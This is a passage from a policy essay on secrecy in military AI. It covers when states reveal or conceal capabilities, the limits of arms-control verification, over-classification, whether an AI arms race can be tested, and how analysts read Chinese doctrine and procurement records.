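Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, describe what they call clandestine capabilities, which exploit weaknesses that the enemy has not noticed. Most weapons benefit from some secrecy, but a new tank still works after the enemy has read about it, while a clandestine capability may stop working entirely once the enemy repairs the weakness. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of alleged American cyber and electronic techniques for disabling North Korean missiles before launch.

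If a state keeps a military capability secret, it gets no deterrence from it. If it announces the capability without proof, the rival may not believe it, and if it demonstrates the capability, the rival may fix the weakness it exploits. When both sides stay silent, they also risk war, because each government knows its own hidden strengths but not the other's, and both may expect to win.

In an interview for International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Long, who by then worked for the US Joint Staff, explained how the pair would decide whether to reveal a capability. Officials can reveal it if they have other means of doing the same job and the rival would be slow to repair the weakness it exploits, but they should hide it indefinitely if it is their only means and the repair would be quick. Other combinations call for judgement.

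The pair take their examples from the Cold War. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence communications to show that Moscow was lying. The Americans had other ways to listen, and changing codes and procedures would have been expensive for the slow-moving Soviet bureaucracy. But the administration kept quiet about CANOPY WING, an alleged electronic warfare programme against Soviet command systems, because the faults it exploited would probably have been fairly easy for the Soviets to fix.

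American submarine tracking depended on secrecy at first, but less so later. In the 1960s the US Navy could follow Soviet missile submarines, which gave Washington a warning of war that it could not easily get elsewhere. Officials expected the Soviets to find a remedy if they learned of this. After a spy ring in the navy told them, the Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines nearer home, and the Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost. By the 1980s the navy was confident that Soviet shipyards would struggle to build quiet submarines whatever the Soviets knew, and its chiefs discussed the subject openly in Congress. Long thinks this openness was fairly effective in shaping the late Cold War competition, though it is hard to know how much it contributed because the Soviet Union was under many other pressures at the time.

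Green and Long see most of the value of disclosure in long peacetime competitions, where a state has time to turn an impression of strength into lasting political gains. In a major war, a state uses its capabilities rather than disclosing them. In a crisis, a demonstration may persuade the rival to back down, but the rival can then repair the weakness it exposed and return to the dispute later. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, described the American policy in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

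A military can also reveal a capability while hiding how it works. Holmes (2020) suggests in *Article Review 145* that a navy could let rivals know it can hit a ship at a certain distance but hide the technical data on the missile and its sensors. According to Green and Long, the Pentagon did something like this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false details about how. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter it.

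Green and Long did not write their test for AI, but it gives fairly clear answers for three kinds of system.

- **A drone swarm.** Much of its strength lies in numbers, and the drones still fly after a rival has seen them. The rival would need time and money to field enough jammers and interceptors, and the swarm's owner probably has artillery and missiles as well. The owner can afford to show the swarm in an exercise. It should hide the radio links and the method by which the drones divide up targets, because a rival could jam or confuse those much sooner.
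- **A targeting model.** Larkspur's owner loses little by admitting that it exists, since a sensible enemy hides its guns anyway. The owner loses a great deal by publishing the error rates and training data, because nets and decoys are cheap and quick to make. Retraining can restore some of the loss, so exposure may be less permanent than it was for submarine tracking.
- **A cyber tool.** If it depends on one flaw in one program, the rival may need only to change a few lines of code and distribute the update. A state with no other way into that network should say nothing. A state with several ways in could sacrifice one to make a point.

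The test supports secrecy about a system's mechanisms and performance much more than secrecy about its existence or purpose. It also implies that public information on military AI over-represents systems whose owners can do without surprise. Some disclosures may be meant to mislead. Mahnken, in *Selective Disclosure*, notes that a state may reveal part of a capability to make competitors spend money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand.

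### What openness can give away

Green and Long deal with what a state chooses to show, but a rival may also want proof that the state is not building something. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the openness needed to provide this proof can make a state easier to attack.

In their model, one state could secretly arm while another watches it. The two can make a deal in which the first stays unarmed and the second rewards it with better terms in their disputes. In any one period, a secret attempt costs the first state *k* and produces the weapon with probability *λ*. If the attempt has not yet succeeded, the watcher detects it with probability *τ*. *G* is how much better off the cheater would be with the new weapon than it would be if caught. *S* is what the two states together save by avoiding arms spending and war. If we leave out the discount for future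 periods, the cheater stays honest only when

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

The right side is the temptation to cheat. The left side is the most the cheater can be offered to stay honest, multiplied by the chance that its cheating is discovered, either because the watcher detects it or because it succeeds and the new weapon becomes known. If, to use invented numbers, cheating has a one-in-ten chance of success, a cost of 1 and a gain of 50, and the joint saving is 10, the watcher must have at least a one-in-three chance of detecting an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

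Sometimes spies and satellites can do this, and the states can make a deal without inspections. Otherwise the first state must admit inspectors, who raise *τ* but may also learn how to defeat that state. A deal therefore requires a minimum level of openness, below which a state would gain by cheating, and a maximum, above which the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one.

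The great powers met this problem between the world wars. They agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in yards that spies could easily watch, but failed to agree on limits for aircraft and armies, which would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because its military stocks had run dangerously low, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". A government may likewise have as much reason to hide an AI system that barely works as one that works well.

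The United States and the Soviet Union later worked around the problem for intermediate-range missiles. American negotiators first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realised that they could not accept the same inspections by the Soviets. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors narrower access. At one production plant, they could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

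An inspector would have a harder time confirming that Larkspur proposes only artillery, because this would probably require examining the model or testing it at length, and either would reveal what it misses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) studied 24 military technologies and found that arms control is least successful when a technology's military and civilian versions look alike and it is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then need to see a lot, and whatever they see exposes other secrets. Of the five technologies in this group, which included cyber weapons and modern drones, states reached an agreement on only one, biotechnology, and that treaty had serious verification problems. AI for targeting seems to belong in this group too.

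Coe and Vaynman's history also shows that secrecy can harm the state that relies on it. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of the office that had hidden its weapons programmes, because the same office guarded his life and the United States was trying to overthrow him. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. Saddam had good reason to fear the inspectors, but his secrecy contributed to the 2003 US invasion that removed him.

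Coe and Vaynman's model is about inspection, which is far more intrusive than publication. Letting foreign officers count its shells would have revealed how few Britain had, but it could have published its rules for using them without revealing this. Anyone who cites the model to defend a classified strategy still has to explain what a rival would do with the specific pages withheld.

### The objection that governments classify too much

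Critics of secrecy can accept these arguments and still argue that officials classify far more than the arguments justify. Under the American order on classification, officials are not supposed to classify information when there is significant doubt that it needs to be classified, but the Pentagon acknowledges that they often classify too much.

In August 2026 the Pentagon asked companies for ideas to replace its largely manual system for classifying information. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, the notice said that hundreds of officials have the authority to make original classification decisions and that they use dated software. It blamed this system for outdated documentation, high error rates and frequent over-classification. The department also had a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

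Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg went further in a memorandum of 5 October, blaming outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission. He wrote that wrong classifications keep other parts of the department from using data. He also thought that delays in releasing information eroded public trust. Within six months the department is to begin a small trial of the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the trial succeeds, the system will become the department's single reference for all original classification decisions, which specially designated officials have made until now.

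These admissions are useful because the department had no obvious wish to embarrass itself, although an office that wants a new system has a motive to describe the old one harshly. "Frequent" is also not a rate, and neither document singles out AI programmes. A successful trial would not necessarily make more information public. Feinberg was mostly concerned with sharing information inside the military, and software that applies the classification rules perfectly will still withhold whatever the rules cover.

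Too much secrecy can weaken the forces it is meant to protect. Green and Long write that even in classified war games, many participants lack access to all the relevant special access programmes. At best, organisers ask them to trust that a secret capability exists and will work, without telling them what it is. One war gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". Commanders who learn of a weapon this way are poorly prepared to plan with it. Holmes adds that a weapon is likely to disappoint in battle if nobody is allowed to practise with it under realistic conditions. This would matter for Larkspur because its crews need to learn when to distrust it.

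Defenders of secrecy reply that classification mistakes call for better sorting, and that wrongly releasing a page is worse than needlessly keeping one secret, because officials can release a secret page later but cannot take back one that a rival has copied. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that under-classified information can expose a capability or plan. He warned that an AI system might misclassify information faster than people do, that an adversary might obtain shared material through an ally with weak cybersecurity, and that a rival could piece together a secret from many harmless releases.

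However, Wallin agreed with the memorandum about over-classification and thought that most information is not sensitive enough for a misclassification to be worrying. If he is right, the defenders of secrecy have a good argument for only a small share of the files.

### Publishing the rules and hiding the performance

A government can also publish the rules its forces follow while keeping the performance of its systems secret. Diplomats treat this as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step meant to reduce mistrust without limiting forces. Puscas (2024) traces such measures through the Cold War in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, written for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 1975, 35 states agreed in Helsinki to notify one another of major military activities. The Vienna Document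 of 1990 included on-site inspections and annual exchanges of military information.

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, Miotto would use a later version of that document as a model for military AI. However, software is harder to count than tanks, and most of the measures Puscas lists concern procedures. States could publish how their lawyers review new weapons, share good practice in testing, and hold regular talks between armed forces about doctrine and situations that might escalate. Puscas regards national defence AI strategies as an early form of confidence-building, but points out that they do not by themselves build trust between adversaries or explain how a state would handle an incident.

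The American-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in 2023, follows this approach. Governments that endorse it agree to say so publicly and to release "appropriate" information on how they carry it out, and each decides what is appropriate. More than 50 states had endorsed it by late 2024, but China and Russia had not. The declaration does not provide for inspections, so outsiders can check whether a government has published something, but not whether its forces comply.

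The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) have produced a more detailed list. *Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026), from the summit in A Coruña, Spain, invites states to share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review and risk assessment, "where consistent with national security". It also suggests visits to facilities where feasible, and arrangements for communication in a crisis. It asks states to keep audit trails of their AI systems but does not ask them to show these to anyone abroad, and it has no provision for verification. Ermert (2026) reports in *Artificial Intelligence* that Germany signed. The United States and China did not, so the two countries most often discussed as rivals in an arms race have not accepted even these voluntary terms.

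The United Nations has more members but has asked for less. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) describe two General Assembly resolutions in *Human Rights in the Shadow of Military Exceptionalism*. The first, in 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect the views of states and others on military AI and write a report. The second, in December 2025, called for an informal exchange on the report, which took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. According to Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, it was the first such meeting under UN auspices. Because the resolutions asked for views, a government could take part fully without naming any of its military AI systems. Vestner and Cleobury (2026), in *AI in the Military Domain*, think the exchange could lead to a permanent forum, but expect this to be difficult because the great powers are reluctant to set norms together.

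Some contact continues outside official channels. UNIDIR (2026) reports that it discussed confidence-building measures for military AI with a centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing that takes part in an unofficial US–China dialogue. Such talks may help each side's experts understand the other's thinking, but they do not commit either government to disclose anything.

Even a published rule can help an enemy. If Larkspur's owner announced that it never proposes targets within 200 metres of a hospital, the enemy would know to place its guns near hospitals. If the owner announced that an officer must check every proposed target, the enemy might put out enough decoys to overwhelm the officers. These risks are reasons to withhold exact distances and times. They are much weaker reasons to withhold the fact that an officer checks each target, since publishing it also reassures allies and gives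 a parliament something to ask about.

Some technical methods might allow checks without full disclosure. Pozniak and Sania suggest stress tests with invented scenarios, closed environments in which auditors can examine a system, and redacted system cards, which describe a model's relevant properties without revealing its secrets. An auditor could then report that Larkspur had passed a test without publishing its errors, much as the sensor at the missile plant gave a simple result. A rival government would still have to trust the auditor and believe that the owner had sent the brigades the same version that was tested.

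## The view that secrecy makes arms-race claims untestable

On this view, people without security clearances can neither confirm nor refute most claims about an AI arms race. If two neighbouring armies both buy targeting software, they could be responding to each other, or each could be replacing old equipment on its own schedule. The documents that would show which explanation is right, such as the intelligence assessment a minister read before approving Larkspur, usually stay secret. A government may have good reasons for withholding them, but outsiders still can't tell whether it is racing.

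### Guesswork about the PLA

Morris, who has worked at the research institute RAND and at the Defense Department, describes the problem China specialists face. The most authoritative books on how the PLA would fight are too old to cover its work on AI, so analysts infer its present plans from these books and from newer articles that are often vague or full of political jargon. Morris thinks reasonable analysts can reach different conclusions from these sources, and he expects less capable ones to mirror-image, which means assuming that a rival would think and act as their own side does. He also expects the US government to keep making worst-case assumptions about China's intentions as long as information is scarce.

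Analysts can conclude that there is an arms race without any evidence from China. An American analyst who believes that Washington is racing, and who assumes that Chinese officials think like American ones, will conclude that Beijing is racing too. An analyst who assumes the worst about Beijing will reach the same conclusion faster.

Morris has taken part in dozens of unclassified war games, including several on the red team, which represents China. He was surprised that many of his teammates wanted to escalate early in the conflict, by attacking Japanese or Philippine civilians or even by launching nuclear weapons at American targets first. He says this contradicts China's past behaviour and its doctrinal texts, which describe a more calculated and defensive approach to escalation. He thinks his teammates were working out what Americans would do in China's place.

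This is one participant's recollection, and he gives no count of games or players. Morris also judges his teammates partly by the same ageing books that he considers a poor guide to how the PLA would fight today. China has not fought a large war since 1979, and his teammates might turn out to be right about the next one. But they had little evidence for their moves, and nobody in the room had recent doctrine to check them against.

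Morris does not claim that outsiders can know nothing. He accepts that classified intelligence fills some of the gaps, though he warns that officials who value it more than open sources can misjudge how China thinks about war. He cites press reports that China's 2021 test of a nuclear-capable missile that circled the globe surprised American intelligence officials. He doubts that newer Chinese texts would necessarily have let anyone predict the test, but they might have helped explain it.

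### How much a secret annex reveals

Secrecy can be weak evidence that a state has something to hide, although outsiders often reason that a state with nothing to hide would publish. The following example uses invented numbers and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, to show how weak this evidence can be.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a state is racing, and then learns that its AI strategy has a classified annex. If the state is racing, there is a 90 percent chance that it would have such an annex. If it is only modernising, the chance is still 80 percent, because it would have error rates and radio frequencies to protect in either case. The analyst's new belief should be

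(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53

In a hypothetical group of 200 states, 100 are racing and 100 are not. Ninety of the racing states have an annex, and so do 80 of the 100 that are not. Of the 170 states with an annex, then, 90 are racing, or about 53 percent.

The annex has raised the analyst's estimate by three percentage points. It would raise one colleague's estimate from 90 percent to 91 and another's from 10 percent to 11, so the two would disagree about as much as before. An analyst who started at 50 percent would need 19 independent clues of this strength to reach 90 percent, and five articles that repeat one leak count as one clue.

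How likely a state is to write a classified annex, whether or not it is racing, is unknown, but American practice suggests that an annex is weak evidence of a race. The Biden administration's NSM-25, which had safety among its stated aims, came with a classified annex, and so did the January 2026 memorandum that directs the Pentagon to treat military AI as a race.

The absence of an annex would be a better clue. With the same numbers, an analyst who knew there was no annex would lower their estimate from 50 percent to 33 percent. However, outsiders can rarely know this, since a government may have an annex it does not acknowledge.

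Some documents would be much stronger evidence. One example would be an internal order telling the army to buy as many copies of Larkspur as the neighbour has of its own system. If such an order were 12 times as likely to turn up when the state is racing as when it is not, finding it would raise a 50 percent belief that the state is racing to 92 percent. Officials have good reason to classify an order like that. Secrecy therefore hinders outsiders mainly by hiding the strong evidence, which leaves them to argue over weak clues.

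### Measuring one state's response to another

Researchers have also tried to detect arms races statistically. Most of them start from a model by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and Quaker who began writing equations about the causes of war while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, gives the two equations as

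d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms, and the left sides are the rates at which those levels change. The terms *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The terms *a* and *b* represent fatigue, which is how much a country's existing arms slow its further buying, and *g* and *h* represent grievances that lead it to arm regardless of what the other does. In an arms race, *k* and *l* are both well above zero. If both are zero, the two countries may still build up arms at the same time, each for its own reasons.

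To estimate *k*, a researcher needs figures for both countries, and the figures for a secret programme contain errors. A simplified version of the equation, again with invented numbers, shows the effect. Suppose that for every ten targeting systems the neighbour adds in a year, Larkspur's owner adds eight in response, so the true response is 0.8. Outside analysts try to count the neighbour's additions and sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, at random. Suppose also that the variance of their errors, a measure of how widely they scatter, equals the variance of the build-up itself. The researcher who compares the two series will then find a response of

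0.8 × (variance of build-up) / (variance of build-up + variance of error) = 0.8 × 1/2 = 0.4

Half of the movement in the analysts' figures is noise, which Larkspur's owner does not respond to, so the response looks half as strong as it is. More years of equally poor figures would only make the estimate settle more firmly on 0.4. A researcher who knew the size of the errors could correct for them, but finding their size requires some accurate counts to compare with the analysts' figures.

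A similar problem may have distorted research on conventional arms. In *Measuring Arms*, Barnum, Fariss and colleagues (2025) warn that missing values and measurement error threaten existing findings based on military spending. They combined many sources into a better dataset and used it to update an earlier study. The estimated effect of a democratic ally on spending was three times as large as before, and the effect of a rise in national income was five times as large. Random error in the older data would have made the earlier estimates too small, but the new dataset's wider coverage could also explain the difference, and neither effect concerns a rival's arms.

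Systematic overestimates affect the result differently from random errors. If analysts count 20 systems too many every year, the estimated response stays at 0.8, because the year-to-year changes are still correct. If they always count double, it falls to 0.4. The worst case is an overestimate that grows. Suppose the neighbour buys the same number of systems every year, but analysts' estimates of its purchases rise by ten a year. Meanwhile, Larkspur's owner buys eight more each year than the year before because it cannot find enough recruits. The researcher then finds a response of 0.8, even though the neighbour's purchases did not increase.

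### Reactions to secret estimates

A further complication is that a government responds to what it believes about its rival. Suppose Larkspur's owner buys 40 systems because its intelligence service reports that the neighbour has 50, when the neighbour has only 20. An outsider who had the correct figure would see a state buying two systems for each one its neighbour owns, and might think it aggressive even though it meant to stay slightly behind.

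During the Cold War, American officials routinely justified increases in defence spending by pointing to Soviet increases, while a growing body of research questioned whether the United States reacted to Soviet spending to any significant degree. Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, built a model of the budget process that included American public opinion and a new estimate of Soviet spending. They found that the United States did react to estimated Soviet spending, and that this reaction accounted for a very substantial part of the American increases after 1978.

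Outsiders had trouble judging the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending. Becker (1980) wrote in *CIA estimates of Soviet military expenditure* that the estimates had an important influence on American military spending, but that the CIA was reluctant to disclose sensitive sources and methods. In 1976 the agency told Congress that its latest estimate was about twice its earlier one. A revision like that can change a country's military budget even if its rival has bought nothing new.

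Cold War researchers had published totals to argue about, but there seems to be no comparable public series for Chinese military AI. The Heritage Foundation's *Cold War Lessons for Estimating the Chinese Defense Budget* calls on the US government to publish its estimates of Chinese defence spending. That would help with half the problem, but the PLA's estimates of American AI would still be secret.

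### What better figures would leave open

Even accurate figures have rarely settled whether two states were racing. Smith reports that most surveys of the research find limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. India and Pakistan fitted better than most from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down around the time both became nuclear powers. Greece and Turkey are among the most promising pairs to study, because they are hostile neighbours with published budgets. In *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005) found some long-run statistical link between the two countries' military spending, but not the kind that Richardson's model predicts.

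Smith attributes part of the difficulty to an identification problem, in which different explanations predict the same figures. Richardson saw the rapid growth of military spending before the First World War as support for his model, but a powerful arms industry at home or a shared third rival can produce the same growth. A researcher can also switch between measures, such as total spending, its share of national income or the number of warheads, until one gives the expected answer. Military AI would offer even more measures to choose from, since people disagree about what to count.

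If the Pentagon and the PLA both published exact counts of their AI systems, researchers would still disagree about why each side had built them. This weakens the claim that secrecy is what makes an arms race untestable. Documents that record officials' reasons would help more than counts, but governments guard such documents at least as closely.

### Public strategies that exaggerate

Public strategies can make a military AI programme look bigger or more advanced than it is, because officials write them partly to impress rivals, legislators, recruits and suppliers. In January 2026 an article in The Conversation criticised the Pentagon's new AI strategy as "AI peacocking", meaning a display for effect. Outsiders still tend to assume that the hidden part of a programme is larger than the visible part.

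The Pentagon said its new AI strategy would make the United States "the world's undisputed AI-enabled fighting force", according to Bernama's *Pentagon Announces Launch Of AI Development Strategy For Defence Sector* (2026). Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) reports that it was the department's third strategy for speeding up AI in four years. In the strategy, Secretary Hegseth gave parts of the department 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data that a May 2021 memorandum had already required. Since he had to repeat the order nearly five years later, the department is probably moving more slowly than its strategy suggests.

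Abou-Elias and Hartung, in *The Pentagon's AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, see the department's enthusiasm for AI as partly a public relations tool for getting more taxpayer money. Companies can also gain. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the spread of the race narrative in Washington to technology firms that had defence business, including Scale AI, which received a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. A financial motive is a reason to want independent evidence for a claim, though it does not make the claim false. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, concluded in March 2026 that many claims about how well military AI works remain untested.

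The strategy may also encourage exaggeration inside the department. Hegseth wrote that military exercises which do not meaningfully include AI would face a funding review, and that funding for AI tools would depend largely on measures of their use and effect. An officer who wants to protect an exercise therefore has a reason to describe ordinary software as AI. There is no public evidence yet that this is happening, but Soviet industry shows how it could. *Rubles, Dollars, and Power* (2018) recounts Marshall and Shulsky's example of glass factories whose output was measured by area. The factories met their targets by making thinner glass, and more of it broke. The same work notes that Soviet leaders probably inflated the national statistics further for propaganda.

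Claims of a lead are especially hard to assess. In January, Hegseth wrote that the United States was ahead of its adversaries in integrating AI into its forces. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* relays a New York Times report that autonomous drones in a Chinese parade "set off alarm bells" in the Pentagon, which concluded that it was behind. Both claims could be true, since a force can lead in planning software and trail in drones. Officials may also have stressed the lead when they wanted to look strong and the gap when they wanted money. The parade was also a display, and outsiders do not know how much the Pentagon based its conclusion on the parade and how much on secret intelligence.

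Even a direct order can be a poor guide to what a government is doing. In early 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using technology from Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to drop its limits on military use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the National Security Agency was still allowed to use Anthropic's products and was testing whether the company's Mythos model could break into well-protected foreign networks. One recently departed official told reporters that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament". Outsiders learned of the continued use from officials who chose to talk.

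### From an unverified race to an order

In her newsletter article *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, Jackie Singh (2026) argues that the term "arms race" carries considerable weight even if nobody can check whether there is a race. She observes that Hegseth never defends the idea of an AI arms race but "treats the race as the weather", a fixed condition within which officials make decisions.

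Once staff accept the race as given, they can fairly easily conclude that speed matters most, that delay is the greatest risk, and that officials should remove whatever causes it. Singh connects this reasoning to Hegseth's instruction to accept the risks of "imperfect alignment" and to the board that meets monthly to waive requirements. She thinks the board leads officials to work through constraints as a queue instead of weighing each on its merits. In her view, the unverifiable claim of a race thus becomes an order that people cannot question.

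Singh is right that Hegseth's public text assumes what it needs to show. But the order is more open to question than she suggests. The board cannot waive requirements that Congress has put into law, and senators can ask the Pentagon for an explanation, as Senator Gallego did over autonomous weapons. Some of what Hegseth ordered would also make sense without a race, since using three-year-old software is a problem for an army regardless of what China does.

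Singh also writes that nobody outside the AI companies can measure who is winning. This claim is too strong for commercial models, which anyone can buy and compare. It is much closer to the truth for military systems, where performance depends on secret data, trained crews and an enemy trying to interfere.

### Claims that outsiders can still test

The usual reply to this view is that uncertainty comes in degrees. An analyst who cannot prove that a race exists may still be able to rule out some versions of it, and people who use the term often mean something narrower that public evidence can support or undermine. Outsiders can test at least the following claims, some only in part.

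- **Military AI takes up a large part of the defence budget.** Paul Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, disputes that there is an arms race in spending. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he put AI at roughly 1 percent of the American defence budget. Secret programmes and loose definitions could change the figure, but they would have to be enormous to make it 20 percent. China's published budget does not allow the same check.
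- **A force uses a particular system in war.** Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, in Operation Epic Fury against Iran. Other reporters and former officials can confirm or deny a claim like this.
- **A government has tied its forces to a rival's.** Before the First World War, Britain had a policy of keeping a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. Anyone could count the ships and see whether it did. No state appears to have published such a rule for AI.
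- **One side's programme was a response to the other's announcement.** If the neighbour invited bids for its software before Larkspur became public, the announcement cannot have been the cause. A spy's report still could have been.
- **China's main aim is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental tasks.** Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi told a hearing that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI", according to a transcript from the U.S. Congress (2025). In later testimony, Chan (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, said that AGI was not Chinese policymakers' goal, and pointed to national programmes for putting AI into manufacturing, health care and government services. Those programmes are good evidence against the congressman's description of China's overall effort, although they cannot exclude a smaller secret project.

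Outsiders cannot yet test other claims, including those about whose targeting software works better, what each government believes about the other's, and how much less either would build if the other stopped. The term "arms race" is about the last of these, and even officials with every clearance may not know the answer. They would have to predict a rival's behaviour in a situation that has not occurred, using assessments of systems that their own side may not understand well. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, raises the question of whether the Pentagon can evaluate its own AI systems before deploying them.

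## The view that open sources reveal enough

An army can keep Larkspur's error rates secret, but building and using the system involves many people who have no access to its secrets. Firms have to know what to bid for, instructors have to teach gunners when to distrust the ranked list, and engineers in different services have to agree on data formats. This work produces documents, many of them public. On this view, an outsider without a clearance who collects enough of them can learn most of what matters about a large military's AI.

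Much of the evidence for this view comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which studies what the PLA writes and buys. Fedasiuk (2021) sums up the view in *We Spent a Year Investigating What the Chinese Army Is Buying* with an old saying: "Show me your budget, and I'll tell you your strategy."

The PLA has a practical reason to publish its tenders. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reports that China's state defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology that intelligentized warfare needs, so the PLA increasingly turns to commercial firms. A public tender can reach software companies that have never sold to an army, which a secret tender would miss because it would reach only suppliers the PLA already knows. Public tenders are therefore likely to be most common where the PLA needs outside firms,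 and scarce where a state arms maker can do the job alone.

### Reading doctrine and journals

Analysts of Chinese military writing first rank each text by the authority of its author and publisher, as Morris does with the PLA's textbooks. The most authoritative author is not always the best informed. A strategist at the Academy of Military Sciences probably has more influence on doctrine than an engineer in a data-link laboratory, but the engineer is more likely to know whether the links work.

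The analyst then records when a term first appears, who uses it and how its meaning changes. Xi Jinping urged the PLA to speed up intelligentization in 2017, and the 2019 defence white paper took up the idea. In its 2021 five-year plan, the government directed the forces to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together. A term that moves from a leader's speech into a national plan has probably become policy.

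When a term disappears, the reason is harder to guess. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) note in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* that Beijing now refers less often in public to "military-civil fusion", its strategy for integrating the civilian and defence economies, although its goals have stayed the same. Anyone who only counted the phrase might conclude that China had dropped the strategy.

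Analysts also have to separate descriptions of foreign forces from recommendations for the PLA. A sentence predicting that drone swarms will overwhelm air defences might be a proposal, a summary of an American programme or a warning about one. An author can also describe a foreign army to make a point about China. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found Chinese authors who described American difficulty getting unmanned systems to work together and drew lessons for the PLA's own standards.

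Finally, the analyst checks the original Chinese. The word *mubiao* can mean a target to shoot at or an object that a sensor detects. In their list of search terms, McFaul and colleagues translate it as "object" in "object detection" and as "target" in "target recognition". Someone who reads "target detection" in the English title of a space tender may think the buyer wants to attack a satellite when the buyer only wants to track it.

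### What Chinese experts think is holding the PLA back

Bresnick used this kind of reading to study what Chinese experts thought of their own side's progress, a question that American assessments had often neglected. He searched CNKI, a Chinese database of academic papers, for articles from 2020 to 2022 whose titles or abstracts combined a term for AI or machine learning with one for weapons, deterrence or strategic stability. He discarded the irrelevant results, read the remaining 130 articles in full, and logged the problems and remedies in the 59 that discussed obstacles.

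People affiliated with the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles, people in the defence industry wrote 16, and academics at universities outside the PLA wrote 12. Most of the other 11 gave no affiliation. More than three quarters of the articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies.

Most of the authors thought the United States was ahead in military AI. One group at Tsinghua University described China's military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be an overstatement. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy wrote that some military data exists only on paper. Others complained that China had little combat data for training AI because it had not fought a war in decades, and that exercises were a poor substitute. They also worried about fragile data links, poor sensors, a lack of common standards, and the impossibility of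 testing an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet.

Many doubted the technology itself. They feared that AI whose outputs nobody could explain or predict might hit civilians or friendly troops, or help start a war. These doubts contradict some American accounts of how China thinks about military AI. The articles are also evidence about an arms race, because American experts increasingly worried that China had overtaken the United States. If experts on each side believe the other is ahead, both governments have a motive to respond, although neither has to follow its experts.

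Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to develop something as evidence that the PLA needed to make progress on it. This inference is debatable. An author who calls for better underwater sensors probably thinks the present ones are inadequate, but researchers everywhere recommend more work on their own subject. One of the most common affiliations in the sample is a data-link laboratory at CETC, a state-owned electronics group, and the laboratory's staff had an obvious interest in better data links.

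Bresnick also warns that authors outside the PLA may not know about its best systems and that insiders who do would be unlikely to discuss them publicly. Censors may have removed some publications. The articles are therefore better evidence of what worries Chinese experts than of which systems the PLA has.

In an earlier study of Chinese journal articles, CSET identified three main obstacles: limited data, staff without enough technical knowledge or security clearances, and a shortage of advanced chips. Both studies found a data problem, so that finding is less likely to be an accident of Bresnick's selection.

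### Turning tenders into data

No analyst could read every procurement record closely. McFaul and colleagues, who studied contract award notices, describe their procedure in enough detail to follow:

1. They collected notices that the PLA had published. A set from January to April 2023 is missing.
2. They searched the notices for Chinese keywords, such as "neural network" and "unmanned", to find those that might involve AI.
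3. They put each candidate through two tests. The first compared the project's title with further lists of AI-related and unrelated terms. In the second, a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, assessed the notice against the study's definition. The team accepted the result if the tests agreed, and a person decided if they did not.
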